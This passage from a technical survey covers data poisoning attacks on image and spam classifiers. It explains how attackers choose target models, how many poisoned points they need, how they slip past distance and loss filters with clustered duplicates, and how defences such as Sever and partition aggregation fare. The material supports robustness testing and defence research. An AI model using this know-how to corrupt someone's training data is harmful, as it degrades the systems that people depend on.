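|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 5% | 1,737 | 874 | 6.7% |
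| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 29.6% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 37.7% |
| Dogfish, 10% | 32 | 15 | 0.8% |
| Dogfish, 20% | 89 | 45 | 2.5% |
| Dogfish, 30% | 169 | 83 | 4.6% |

At a poisoning fraction of 3%, the bound rules out all three MNIST models and the worst Dogfish one. It doesn't rule out the other two Dogfish models, although the attack used more than 3% to reach one of them. The attack used about twice as many points as the bound on Dogfish and 1.3 to 2 times as many on MNIST 1–7, so a more efficient attack may exist. On the Adult income data, where the attacker wants errors on one subgroup, the bound was 86% to 89% of the number used, so a more efficient attack could save few points.

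These figures apply to particular models, so a different model with 5% error on MNIST 1–7 might need fewer than 874 points. Suya and colleagues also give a version of the bound for landing near the target instead of exactly on it. Its allowance for the distance grows with the number of clean points, so on a large dataset the bound can quickly become too weak to rule anything out.

Calculating the bound this way is slow because it requires running the attack first. For a quick screen, a tester can use comparison models that don't require the attack, such as the clean model and a few shrunken copies of the target. The maximum in the denominator can also be hard to find. Suya and colleagues could find it for SVMs but only approximate it for logistic regression. Underestimating it makes the bound too high, so they reported no bounds for logistic regression.

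### Where passing the test is not enough

For a neural network, the test covers only the last layer. The same poisoned points must also cancel the gradients of the earlier layers, and τ does not account for those gradients. A target whose τ exceeds the available fraction is still out of reach, but a target that passes the test may be out of reach too.

τ also doesn't account for limits on the inputs. It is computed from the target and the clean data, so it is the same whether a poisoned pixel can take any value or has to stay between 0 and 1. Such limits can decide whether an attack works. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* reports that gradient cancelling against a single trainable layer did 29.54 points of damage at a 3% poisoning fraction with unrestricted images, but 2.50 when the attack also had to keep the images similar to clean ones. Engstrom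 and colleagues got less than 1 point from gradient cancelling with valid pixels, which is another reason not to read a low τ as a sign of danger.

Even if the gradient at the target is zero, a network's training may not end there. The gradient is also zero at a saddle point or a maximum, and training that starts from random weights may settle in a different minimum. Lu and colleagues say that their definition could include conditions on curvature or stability, but their tests don't use any. The only way to find out where training ends is to retrain the model on the poisoned data, preferably from several random starts.

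### Estimating how hard one test point is to poison

The 2026 revision of *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies τ to targeted attacks on single test images. It starts from the clean model and takes a single gradient step towards the attacker's chosen wrong label, using a binary search to find the smallest step that changes the prediction. The size of that step is one measure of the attack's difficulty. The second is the τ of the resulting weights, which serve as the target. Neither measure requires running an attack. Calculating τ for all nine wrong labels of one CIFAR-10 image takes about 30 seconds, while a single attack experiment could take up to 100 minutes.

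The paper compares these estimates with real attacks on 1,000 test images. The attacks replaced 1% of the training data with slightly altered images. For each of the ten true classes, the paper identifies the wrong labels that were easiest and hardest to induce. Average τ was lower for the easiest label, as it should be, in eight classes, but higher for dogs and horses. For ships, average τ was 0.23% for the easiest label, where 93% of attacks succeeded, and 0.34% for the hardest, where 67% did.

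All of these averages are below the 1% that the attacker had, so τ did not predict that the typical attack in any group would fail. Many attacks failed anyway, with only 57% succeeding for the hardest label on planes. One likely reason is that the attacker could make only small changes to the images, which τ does not account for. The estimates also vary from image to image, with standard deviations usually larger than the averages. They are better suited to choosing which images to examine more closely than to certifying that any one image is safe.

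## Picking one target for a given number of poisoned points

An attacker can cause test errors without making the retrained model match the target exactly. A model that gets only halfway to a very inaccurate target may make more mistakes than one that reaches a mildly inaccurate target. With a fixed number of poisoned points, the attacker therefore has to decide how inaccurate the target should be.

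When Koh and colleagues ran the KKT attack on their candidates, they noticed that aiming at a very bad model that the attack could not reach sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching a modestly bad one. They gave no figures, but Suya and colleagues' experiments with the greedy online attack can be used to check the claim.

### Dogfish at matched budgets

For each dataset and learner, Suya and colleagues made three target models with increasing error and ran the greedy attack on each until the retrained model was within a set distance of the target. They recorded test accuracy after adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each run's poisoned points. The runs used different numbers of points, but some of their checkpoints fall at almost the same number. The table groups these checkpoints for Dogfish, where 3% of the training set is 54 points. Each figure is the retrained model's test error.

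| Learner | Poisoned points | 10% target | 20% target | 30% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 18–19 | 8.8% | 4.3% | not reported |
| SVM | 32–36 | 10.2% | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| SVM | 68–71 | not reported | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Logistic regression | 24–25 | 10.3% | 6.8% | not reported |
| Logistic regression | 36–37 | 10.8% | not reported | 7.7% |
| Logistic regression | 48–50 | 10.8% | 11.8% | not reported |
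| Logistic regression | 62–72 | 11.0% | 14.7% | 14.3% |

With 32 to 36 poisoned points, the SVM does worst when the attacker picks the mildest target. It misclassifies 61 of the 600 test images with the 10% target and 26 with the 30% target. The pattern seems to reverse for logistic regression with 62 to 72 points, where both of the more ambitious targets cause more errors than the mild one.

Most of this contrast comes from the number of points. At 36 or 37 points, logistic regression also has a higher error with the 10% target than with the 30% one. By 62 points, the retrained model has already reached the 10% target's own error of 11.0%, so that target can't raise the error further. The SVM's 10% target has an error of 10.7%, so with about 70 points the 20% target produces a higher error too.

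The best target therefore changes with the budget. For the SVM, the 20% target gives 11.3% error at 53 points, slightly more than the 10% target could give even if the attack reached it exactly. The attacker should switch between these two targets at almost exactly the usual budget limit of 3%.

A new sample of dogs and fish could change the order of two close results. The difference between 14.7% and 14.3%, for example, is two or three images. Suya and colleagues repeated every run four times and nearly always got identical errors, but the repeats used the same images and targets, so they show only that the attack is stable.

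### MNIST 1–7 at matched budgets

This table shows the same comparison on MNIST 1–7 for much larger budgets, starting at about 6% of the training set.

| Learner | Poisoned points | 5% target | 10% target | 15% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1,042–1,238 | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| SVM | 3,275–3,715 | not reported | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| Logistic regression | 756–845 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Logistic regression | 1,563–1,690 | not reported | 8.6% | 6.7% |
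| Logistic regression | 2,113–2,344 | not reported | 9.6% | 9.3% |

The 10% target gives the highest error in every row. The difference is most striking for the SVM at about 3,300 to 3,700 points, where the 15% target does far less harm even though it gets more points. With 3,715 poisoned points, more than a quarter of the size of the clean data, the 15% target raises the SVM's test error only from 1.1% to 2.7%.

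One result for the SVM directly supports the observation by Koh and colleagues. With 2,183 points, the attack on the 10% target produced a model with 7.9% error. The 5% target has an error of 6.0%, so reaching it exactly would have done less damage. Suya and colleagues computed a lower bound of 3,850 points for the model at the end of the 10% run, so an attacker with 2,183 points could not have produced that model by any method, but still gained by aiming toward it.

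Suya and colleagues similarly found that target models with more error than the attacker wants, and a low loss on clean data, often need fewer poisoned points to produce the desired error. For logistic regression on MNIST 1–7, the attack needed 756 points to reach 4.8% error with the 5% target. With the 10% target, it needed about 530 points to reach the same error, an estimate interpolated between checkpoints.

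An attacker can use this to search for a target, trying a more ambitious one if the retrained model reaches the current target and also trying a milder one if it falls far short. The middle target was never the worst in the rows with three results, so it seems reasonable to search coarsely over a few levels and then more finely around the best one. Three targets per learner are too few to show that this always works.

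### Two targets with the same error

Another experiment in the same paper shows that the SVM's 15% target did poorly because of the particular target used, not because 15% error is too ambitious for MNIST 1–7 at these budgets. In that experiment, Suya and colleagues used a 15% target from their adaptive recipe, which chooses new points to flip as the model changes. The table compares its result with the best result from the original targets at a similar number of points.

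| Poisoned points, adaptive / original | Adaptive 15% target | Best original target |
|---|---|---|
| 650 / 695 | 3.8% | 3.9% (5% target) |
| 1,951 / 2,183 | 11.4% | 7.9% (10% target) |
| 3,902 / 3,275 | 15.7% | 9.1% (10% target) |

The adaptive target matches the 5% target at the smallest budget and beats the 10% target with fewer points at the middle budget. At the largest budget it has about 600 more points, but they cannot explain much of its lead, because the original 10% target gives only 9.3% error even with 4,366 points.

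A target's error is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to reach. An attacker who tries only one target at each error level may conclude that 10% is the best level, when a better 15% target would have caused more error with the same number of poisoned points. It is safer to generate several candidates at each level, with different clean losses and different points flipped, before ruling out that level.

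### Why the learner and the attack matter

Some difference between the two learners remains on Dogfish even when the budgets match. Both 30% targets have almost the same error (32.8% for the SVM and 32.7% for logistic regression), and both runs have similar lengths. The retrained models differ mainly at the start:

| Share of the run | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (34 or 36 points) | 4.3% | 7.7% |
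| 40% (68 or 72 points) | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| 60% (101 or 109 points) | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| 80% (135 or 145 points) | 24.8% | 24.3% |

Logistic regression starts making the target's mistakes with fewer poisoned points than an SVM needs, so the attacker loses less by choosing a target that needs more points than are available. The shape of the loss may explain this. The hinge loss has a corner at a margin of 1, and clean points exactly there can keep the SVM's weights from changing until the poisoned points overcome them. This is why the SVM in the four-place example did not change until the flipped copies outnumbered the clean points. The logistic loss has no corner, so every added point shifts the weights a little.

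Suya and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also generated the targets separately for each learner, so the SVM may have received a worse 30% target. Testing several targets of equal error on both learners would help separate the two explanations.

The best target also depends on the attack. The KKT attack is designed to cancel the target's whole gradient, which may be impossible with too few points. Suya and colleagues think this is why it sometimes fails. The greedy attack only adds the most useful point at each step. On the SVM's 15% target for MNIST 1–7, the KKT attack produced 1.7% error with 4,954 points and 17.3% with 6,192, while the greedy attack produced 7.3% and 14.1%. The KKT attack therefore does worse than the greedy attack when the target is slightly beyond the budget, and slightly better when it is just within it.

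A failing attack can also hide the differences between targets. Against logistic regression on MNIST 1–7, the KKT attack left test error between 2.5% and 4% at every budget with all three targets. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the choice of target hardly matters.

### The selection routine of Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues describe a routine for choosing a target for gradient cancelling:

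1. Make a series of corrupted models with increasing relative weight changes.
2. Calculate τ for each one and drop those whose τ is above the available poisoning fraction.
3. Run the attack on the rest, with a poisoning fraction close to τ, and keep the targets for which the attack's final loss is less than a tenth of its initial loss.
4. From those that remain, choose the target with the largest drop in accuracy on validation data.

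A target can pass the check in step 3 even if the poisoned points leave a substantial part of the clean data's gradient uncancelled. The attack's loss is half the squared length of the combined gradient, so reducing the loss to a tenth of its original value reduces the gradient's length only to about a third.

For a convex model trained with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², the leftover gradient does limit how far the retrained model can be from the target. If $r$ is the gradient of the full training objective at the target $\theta^*$, and $\hat\theta$ is the retrained model, then

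$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lambda}.$$

This holds because the penalty makes the gradient change by at least λ for every unit of distance, and the gradient at $\hat\theta$ is zero. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.09 for Enron, so a leftover gradient of length 0.009 would put the retrained model within 0.1 of the target. A large leftover gradient means only that the model may land elsewhere, and doesn't indicate how many mistakes it will make there. For neural networks, the size of the leftover gradient doesn't guarantee that the retrained model will be either near the target or far from it.

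The routine suits someone who wants to produce particular weights, but it can throw away the best target for causing errors. Lu and colleagues' own results show this for the fully connected network on MNIST. With as many poisoned points as clean ones, an attacker could choose between these two targets:

| Target | τ | Target's own damage | Damage after retraining | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model produced by TGDA | 95% | 5.49 points | 4.99 points | keeps it |
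| Corrupted model | 248% | 20.03 points | 12.05 points | drops it |

The corrupted model is more than twice as valuable to the attacker, even though the attack falls far short of reaching it. At a poisoning fraction of 3%, the same rule would exclude every target in the paper's main comparison.

Lu and colleagues do not report which milder targets would have passed at 3%, or how much damage they would have done, so we don't know how much damage an attacker would give up by following the routine there. Some damaging targets might pass if their weights were shrunk, but the routine as written varies only the size of the corruption.

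When the goal is to measure the worst damage, τ is more useful for deciding which targets to try first. The attacker can start with targets whose τ is low for their error, then try the others if computing time remains. The gradient check is still worth recording because it helps tell whether a poor result came from missing the target or from choosing one that does little damage. The attacker should base the final choice on the model the learner gets after retraining with the real budget.

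Step 4 is ambiguous on this last point, as it could refer to the drop in accuracy of the corrupted model itself or of the model retrained on the poisoned data. The choice of target could depend on which is meant, because a target can pass the earlier check even if the attack has not quite reached it.

### Which data should score the candidates

Koh and colleagues used the test set both to make the candidate targets and to choose one. For each candidate, they tried seven ways of splitting the poisoned points between the two classes and kept the split with the highest test error. They then chose the candidate with the highest test loss. The final figure may therefore overstate the damage on new emails.

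A rough calculation shows how much the final choice alone could inflate the measured error. If a model's true error is 22.5%, its measured error on a random set of 1,035 emails has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose 48 candidates, the number left for Enron after pruning, all had this same true error and their measured errors varied independently. The highest measured error would then be about 2.9 points above the true error. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the candidates make many of the same mistakes, but the KKT attack's lead over the influence attack on Enron was only 4.2 points.

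A candidate with higher test loss does not necessarily make more errors, so an attacker who cares about the number of errors should rank the candidates by error rather than loss.

Clean training data are a poor substitute for test data. Dogfish has 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images, and Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to exploit overfitting on it. With more features than points, a linear model can often fit nearly all of its training data, clean and poisoned, and still do badly on new images. The penalty on large weights limits this, but the error on the training images could still greatly understate the damage, so ranking targets by that error could favour the wrong one.

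Using separate validation data avoids both problems. Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images for validation, and TinyImageNet already comes with a validation set of 10,000 images. Suya and colleagues also split the training data for two of the rival attacks in their comparison, because those attacks need validation data to compute their gradients. The attacker trained models on 70% of the training data and used the other 30% for validation, while the learner still trained on all the training data plus the poisoned points.

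A tester can use the same arrangement to choose a target. The attacker flips labels and ranks candidates using only the validation part, and the tester uses the test set once, to measure the damage from the chosen target. If the test set is small, as with the 600 images of Dogfish, the tester should also report the uncertainty. At 10% error, the standard deviation from the choice of test images alone is about 1.2 percentage points.

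Training a neural network adds another source of randomness. Suya and colleagues attacked a small network on MNIST 1–7 with label-flipped points equal to half the training data, and accuracy on the digit they were attacking varied widely between runs that differed only in the random order of the data. Changing the initial weights also had a large effect. An attacker who retrains once for each target may therefore pick one whose run happened to produce low accuracy. Averaging over several retrainings makes the ranking more reliable but takes several times as much computation.

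### What it costs to try many targets

The KKT attack is fast enough to try many targets on a dataset like Enron. It reached 17% test error in 27 seconds, which covered at least one full target, since Koh and colleagues recorded the error after finishing each one. If every target took 27 seconds, all 48 would take about 22 minutes, not counting the time to train the candidates. The influence attack took 286 minutes to reach the same error, enough time for the attacker to search the whole list a dozen times with the KKT attack.

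The min-max attack is much slower. It took 28 minutes to process its first target, which gave 23.0% error. At that rate, 48 targets would take more than 22 hours on the same two processor cores. The targets are independent, so an attacker with more machines can divide them up. An attacker can also screen all the targets with the KKT attack and run the min-max attack only on the few best, although the two attacks may not rank the targets in the same order.

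The greedy attack's advantage is that a single run on a target also gives the result for every smaller budget. To measure the damage at 1%, 2% and 3%, a tester needs only one greedy run per target, but a separate KKT run for each fraction. However, the greedy attack needs thousands of retrainings for the MNIST 1–7 targets. Suya and colleagues found that adding two copies of each point roughly halved the time on that dataset and reduced the attack's success by at most 0.7%. That loss is small compared with the differences between targets in the tables above, so the faster version is good enough for a first pass.

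For large neural networks, trying every candidate target may take too much compute. Lu and colleagues ran gradient cancelling for 1,000 passes in every experiment and then retrained the network from scratch. A tester who can try only a handful of targets should choose ones of different strengths and state how many they tried.

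## Targets when data are filtered or only part of the model is trained

Many learners discard suspicious points before training. The poisoned points must then pass the filter as well as cancel the clean data's gradient, so filtering may make some targets unreachable.

Koh and colleagues tested five filters. Each one scores every training point and discards the highest-scoring 5% of points in each class.

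| Filter | Points it discards | How the attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | far from the average of their class | search only within the allowed distance |
| Slab | far from their class average along the line joining the two averages | search only within the allowed band |
| Loss | badly fitted by a model trained on all the data | require a low loss under the target |
| Singular value | far from the main directions in which the data vary | place many copies together |
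| Nearest neighbour | far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | place many copies together |

The distance filter was essential because it limits how far out a poisoned point can lie. The last two filters added almost nothing. An attacker needs only two distinct points against an SVM, so copies of them can form two tight clusters where every point has close neighbours. Deleting duplicates would not stop this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

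### How a filter removes targets

The four-place example shows how much a distance filter can change the poisoning fraction needed to reach a target. Every clean point lies at a distance of 2 from its class average, so suppose the filter keeps points up to that distance and computes the averages from the clean data. The table gives the fraction for each of the three targets with 50% error.

| Target's weights | Clean loss | No limit on features | With the distance filter |
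|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.26) | 0.51 | 1% | 83% |
| (½, ½) | 0.75 | 25% | 83% |
| (0, ½) | 1 | any fraction above 0 | 81% |

An attacker with a 3% poisoning fraction could reach the first and third targets without the filter, but with it all three targets require far more poisoned points than the attacker has. For the first two targets, the best poisoned point that passes the filter is at (−0.6, 1.2) with the label +1. This point has too little effect on the trained model to replace the distant points that made the first target seem easy to reach.

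A tester can screen targets for this before running an attack. An earlier inequality says that poisoning can raise a target's clean loss above the clean model's by at most ε*M*, where *M* is the clean model's largest loss on any allowed point. For a linear SVM and a distance filter, *M* has a simple formula:

$$M = \max_y \bigl[\,1 - y\,\theta_c\cdot\mu_y + R_y\lVert\theta_c\rVert\,\bigr],$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average of class $y$ and $R_y$ is the filter threshold for that class. In the example this gives 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, so at a 3% fraction no reachable target has a clean loss above 0.06. That rules out every target in the table.

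The formula holds the filter fixed, but a real filter computes its averages from data that includes the poison, so an attacker can shift them. This matters mostly for large attacks. With a poisoning fraction of 30% on MNIST 1–7, Koh and colleagues' influence attack raised test error by 1.1 percentage points when the filter was held fixed and by 7.5 when it was repeatedly updated during the attack. With a fraction of 3% on Enron, updating the filter added only a few points.

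The analysis also assumes that the filter keeps all the clean data. Koh and colleagues make the same assumption and note that it favours the defender, because a cleverer attacker might cause the filter to discard useful clean points.

### Filters that use the training loss

A loss filter is harder to plan around, because the points it discards depend on the model that the attack produces. The learner first trains on all the data, including the poison, and then discards the points that this model fits worst. An attacker without a target must choose between points with a high loss under the current model, which are likely to be discarded, and points with a low loss, which barely change the model.

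A target helps the attacker choose poison points that pass the filter. If the attack works, the first model will be close to the target, so points that the target fits well should pass even if the current model fits them badly. In the min-max attack, Koh and colleagues capped each point's hinge loss under the target at 0.25. Their results were fairly robust to the choice of limit.

The table gives test error at a poisoning fraction of 3%. Results for attacks with a target model are for the filter that best protected the learner, and the result for the attack without one is for the loss filter.

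| Dataset | Min-max attack | Clean test error | Test error after the attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | No target | 2.9% | 10.0% | 7.1 points |
| Enron | With a target | 2.9% | 23.7% | 20.8 points |
| IMDB | With a target | 11.9% | 29.2% | 17.3 points |

On Enron, testing the loss filter with only the version that has no target model would show about a third of the damage that the version with a target does. The comparison is fairly clean, because both versions used the same techniques to produce whole-number word counts and keep the poisoned points close together. The version with a target could also pick the best of many candidate targets, but this probably explains little of the gain, because the first target tried already gave 23.0% test error under the distance filter.

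The hinge loss helps explain why a loss filter offers so little protection once the attack has a good target. If the first model misclassifies more than 5% of a class, the 5% that the filter removes from that class all have a loss of 1 or more, so poisoned points with a loss near 0.25 stay in the data. The discarded points may well be clean emails that the poisoned model misclassifies, which were counteracting the poison.

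Poisoned points may therefore be harder to hide with a mild target than with an ambitious one. If the poisoned model misclassifies only 2% of a class, the filter also has to discard some correctly classified points, which could include the poisoned ones. The errors also have to occur in both classes. If the target makes all its mistakes on ordinary email, they don't help hide poisoned points labelled as spam.

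Some slack is useful because the attack finds fractional word counts and then rounds them at random. Rounding a count of 0.01 up to 1 can sharply raise a point's loss if the model gives that word a large weight.

### When the learner is not the one the attacker expected

In the attacks described so far, the attacker knows exactly how the learner trains. Koh and colleagues also built attacks for one learner and tested them on another, using the Enron data. Between the two learners, they varied the penalty on large weights, the training procedure and the loss function.

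A change in the penalty moves the solution away from the target even if the attack was perfect. Suppose the attacker assumed a penalty strength of λ and the learner uses λ′. The gradient at the target $\theta^*$ is then (λ′ − λ)$\theta^*$ instead of zero. Using the earlier bound on how far a retrained model can be from its target,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert \le \frac{|\lambda'-\lambda|}{\lambda'}\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert .$$

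The attacks assumed λ = 0.09, and the learner's λ ranged from 0.009 to 0.9. At λ = 0.9, the retrained model's distance from the target is at most 0.9 times the target's length, and much of that distance may be shrinkage that leaves the predictions unchanged. At λ = 0.009, the bound is 9 times the target's length, so the retrained model could end up far from the target.

The min-max attack did much better than this bound suggests. At λ′ = 0.009 it still produced 22% test error under the distance filter, while the error from the influence attack, which has no target, fell below 10%. The target may explain this difference, but the two attacks also build their poisoned points differently.

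A stronger penalty generally increased the damage under the distance filter. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily penalised model cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned points, so it fits the clean ones worse. They advise attackers to plan for a weaker penalty than expected, since attacks are most likely to fail when the penalty is weak.

The other two changes were training with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent instead of finding the exact minimum, and using the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The logistic loss changes the gradient from every point. For example, a point with a margin of 2 has zero gradient under the hinge loss but 12% of its maximum gradient under the logistic loss, so gradients that cancelled for an SVM no longer cancel.

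The influence, KKT and min-max attacks stayed effective after both changes, except under the loss filter, which reduced the damage significantly. The poisoned points had a low loss under the model the attacker expected, but not necessarily under the one the learner trained. Koh and colleagues recommend a stricter limit on the points' loss under the target model, which would leave more room for error.

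A worst-case measurement of a loss filter should not count protection that depends on the attacker guessing the learner wrongly. The tester should choose the targets again for the learner's actual penalty, training procedure and loss. Reusing poisoned points made for another learner measures how well the attack transfers rather than its worst-case effect.

### Gradient cancelling against Sever

*Sever* filters training points by their gradients instead of their features. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and discards the points that are outliers along it. Lu and colleagues tested it on MNIST against gradient cancelling with corrupted models as targets. The table gives the damage in percentage points, alongside the results of the earlier clipping test.

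| MNIST model | Poisoning fraction | No defence | Sever | Clipping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Fully connected network | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Fully connected network | 10% | 9.77 | 7.66 | 5.10 | 4.46 |
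| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |

(The undefended figure for logistic regression at 3% is 22.97 in the paper's main comparison.)

At a 3% poisoning fraction, Sever removed about as much of the damage as clipping did, but their effects overlap. For logistic regression, Sever removed only another 1.62 points once the attacker had clipped the images. Both probably work against the same extreme inputs, which a small attack needs because each poisoned example has to cancel a large share of the clean gradient.

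At a 10% poisoning fraction, Sever removed only 4.04 of the 63.83 points of damage to logistic regression, while clipping removed 37.06. A larger attack can spread its effect over more data points, so each one stands out less. Sever did badly even though it discarded as many data points as the attacker had added, a number a real defender would have to guess.

These figures do not show the worst damage an attacker could do to a learner that uses Sever, because Lu and colleagues chose neither the targets nor the poisoned points with Sever in mind. A target with a smaller clean gradient would require less from each poisoned point and might therefore be harder for Sever to stop. Evaluations of Sever should include such targets, even if they do less damage than the others without a defence.

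Two other defences barely affected the attack. A filter that removes points with a large estimated influence on the model reduced the damage to logistic regression at 3% poisoning from 22.79 points to 21.99. *MaxUp*, which trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each image, reduced it to 22.59.

Lu and colleagues also tried Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. This undermines the choice of target because no single model trains on the data the attacker planned for. With a poisoning fraction of 0.8% and 1,200 parts, the method reduced the damage to logistic regression from 8.25 points to 4.68.

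However, splitting the data lowered the fully connected network's accuracy on clean data from 98.04% to 94.65%. This loss of 3.39 points is larger than the 2.25 points of damage the attack did to the undefended network. A tester should therefore report the defended model's clean accuracy along with the damage.

### Attacking only the last layer

Many developers take an *encoder*, a network that someone else has already trained to turn images into lists of features, and train only a final linear layer on their own labelled data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang, Kamath and Yu, 2024) studies attacks on this last layer when the encoder is trustworthy and stays fixed.

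The target is easier to specify when the encoder is fixed and only the last layer is trained. The attacker corrupts only that layer's weights, and the poisoned points have to cancel only that layer's gradient. Training the last layer is a convex problem, so a zero gradient means that the target minimises the training loss, which is not guaranteed when the whole network is trained.

The CIFAR-10 experiments covered two cases. In *fine-tuning*, the encoder had learned from the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, and clean accuracy was 89.71%. In *transfer learning*, it had learned from ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and clean accuracy was 93.03%. Each target came from a single gradient step with a relative weight change of 1.

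The table gives the damage in percentage points. The constrained attacks clip the poisoned images to the normal pixel range and penalise differences from the clean originals. TGDA is the earlier attack without a target model.

| Attack | Fine-tuning, 3% | Fine-tuning, 100% | Transfer, 3% | Transfer, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself, without retraining | 36.56 | 36.56 | 43.64 | 43.64 |
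| Gradient cancelling, unconstrained | 29.54 | 36.56 | 39.35 | 43.55 |
| TGDA, unconstrained | 4.28 | 19.33 | 5.19 | 20.10 |
| Gradient cancelling, constrained | 2.50 | 14.38 | 4.40 | 16.98 |
| TGDA, constrained | 2.19 | 11.05 | 3.32 | 13.06 |

Without constraints on the poisoned images, gradient cancelling did about seven times as much damage as TGDA at a 3% poisoning fraction. With constraints, its lead in fine-tuning shrank to 0.31 points (31 of the 10,000 test images). Most of the advantage of having a target came from images that a simple check would reject. At 3%, the unconstrained images looked like noise, and their pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal in fine-tuning and 290 times larger in transfer learning.

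In another experiment, the attacker could insert poisoned features directly, without having to find images that produce them. Gradient cancelling then did 36.61 points of damage in fine-tuning at a 3% poisoning fraction, almost exactly as much as the target itself, with poisoned features only about four times larger than normal ones. The attack could therefore reach the target using poisoned features, but it could not find normal-looking images that the encoder would turn into those features.

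*Feature matching* is meant to close this gap by first finding the poisoned features, then adjusting clean images until the encoder's output is close to them, with a penalty on visible changes. With a strong penalty, the images stayed in the normal range and did 6.30 points of damage in fine-tuning at 3%, more than twice as much as constrained gradient cancelling. Weaker penalties raised the damage to 12.44 and 14.37 points, but people could easily spot the altered images.

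In transfer learning, the results depended heavily on whether anyone filtered the images:

| Penalty on visible changes | Damage before filtering | Abnormal images, out of 1,500 | Damage after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 21.53 points | 181 | 7.21 points |
| Weaker | 33.45 points | 274 | 6.65 points |

The weaker penalty leads to far more damage than the stronger one on unfiltered data, but slightly less once the learner removes images with abnormally large pixel values. An evaluator who ranks attacks or targets on unfiltered data could therefore choose the wrong one for a system that does even basic checks.

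The pattern was similar with a vision transformer, the image encoder from CLIP (a model trained on pairs of images and captions) and the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. In these tests, at a poison fraction of 3%, constrained gradient cancelling did 3.29 to 4.39 points of damage, and feature matching did 6.33 to 7.05 points after abnormal images were removed.

PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images of lymph-node tissue, was more vulnerable. Adding 150 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones lowered accuracy by 11.03 and 15.33 points in the two attacks. Lu, Yang, Kamath and Yu suggest that a last layer is easier to poison when it is trained on images very different from those used to train the encoder.

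All these attacks used target models that lowered accuracy by 36 to 50 points. Such severe targets suit an attacker who can use any inputs, but a milder target might do more damage when the images have to look normal. The experiments did not vary the target's severity, so the results for normal-looking images probably don't show the worst case.

The same gap between gradients and inputs appears in privacy research. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a filter for a training method that adds noise to gradients to protect personal data. Its attack uses the idea of gradient cancelling but has no damaging target model, because it aims to expose private information. Two groups of artificial gradients that cancelled each other got past the filter, but attempts to do the same with actual inputs failed. The main difficulty was making the gradients large enough,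 since it is easier to find an input whose gradient has the right direction than one whose gradient has the right size.

### Removing the poison after training

A learner may discover the poisoned points only once the model is in use. *Machine unlearning* methods try to remove the influence of chosen training points from a finished model without retraining it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods against various kinds of poisoning, including indiscriminate attacks. They found that the methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning, and concluded that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

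With a convex loss, retraining on only the clean data recovers the clean model, whatever target the attacker chose. Unlearning starts from the poisoned model, so its success could depend on the target. Two targets with the same test error may lie at very different distances from the clean model, and the more distant one may be harder to undo. This could be tested by applying an unlearning method to several equally damaged models, each poisoned toward a different target, and comparing how much accuracy each model regains.

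## How much the choice of target changes the damage

Few published experiments change the target while keeping the data, learner, attack and number of poisoned points the same. The table lists the main ways of making a target and the comparisons that exist.

| Method | How the attacker makes the target | What the attacker needs | Learners tried | Same attack, different targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
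| Label flipping | trains on clean data plus flipped points | training data and procedure, test or similar data | SVM, logistic regression | yes, against adaptive flipping on MNIST 1–7 |
| Adaptive label flipping | picks new points to flip as the model gets worse | the same | SVM, logistic regression | yes, against the original recipe on MNIST 1–7 |
| Gradient corruption | moves the clean weights along the gradient | clean weights, data for the gradient | logistic regression, neural networks, last layers | yes, against TGDA's end models on MNIST |
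| Random corruption | adds noise to the clean weights | clean weights | logistic regression, small networks | no, only the damage before retraining |
| Shrinking | scales down an existing target | a target | logistic regression, small networks | yes, against the full-size target on MNIST |
| Copying another attack | keeps the model that the other attack produced | whatever that attack needs | logistic regression, small networks | yes, against gradient corruption on MNIST |

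The target made the most difference for logistic regression on MNIST. Lu and colleagues tested gradient cancelling there at a poisoning fraction of 3%. It did 2.66 points of damage when aimed at TGDA's end model, 22.97 when aimed at a corrupted model and 44.11 when aimed at the same corrupted model at half size. The attack did almost 17 times as much damage with the best target as with the worst. However, it could use any pixel values, and nobody has repeated the whole comparison with valid images. Suya and colleagues compared the two label-flipping recipes using valid images and found a much smaller difference in damage.

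No experiment has tried the same attack with both a label-flipped target and a corrupted one. Lu and colleagues call label flipping a rudimentary way to make targets, but label-flipped targets have been tested mostly on two-class problems with linear models, and corrupted ones mostly on problems with ten or more classes. Lu and colleagues did run gradient cancelling on MNIST 1–7, but they plotted the remaining gradient, not the damage. Corrupted targets are probably better for neural networks, where label flipping barely works. For linear models the question is open, and settling it would take little computation.

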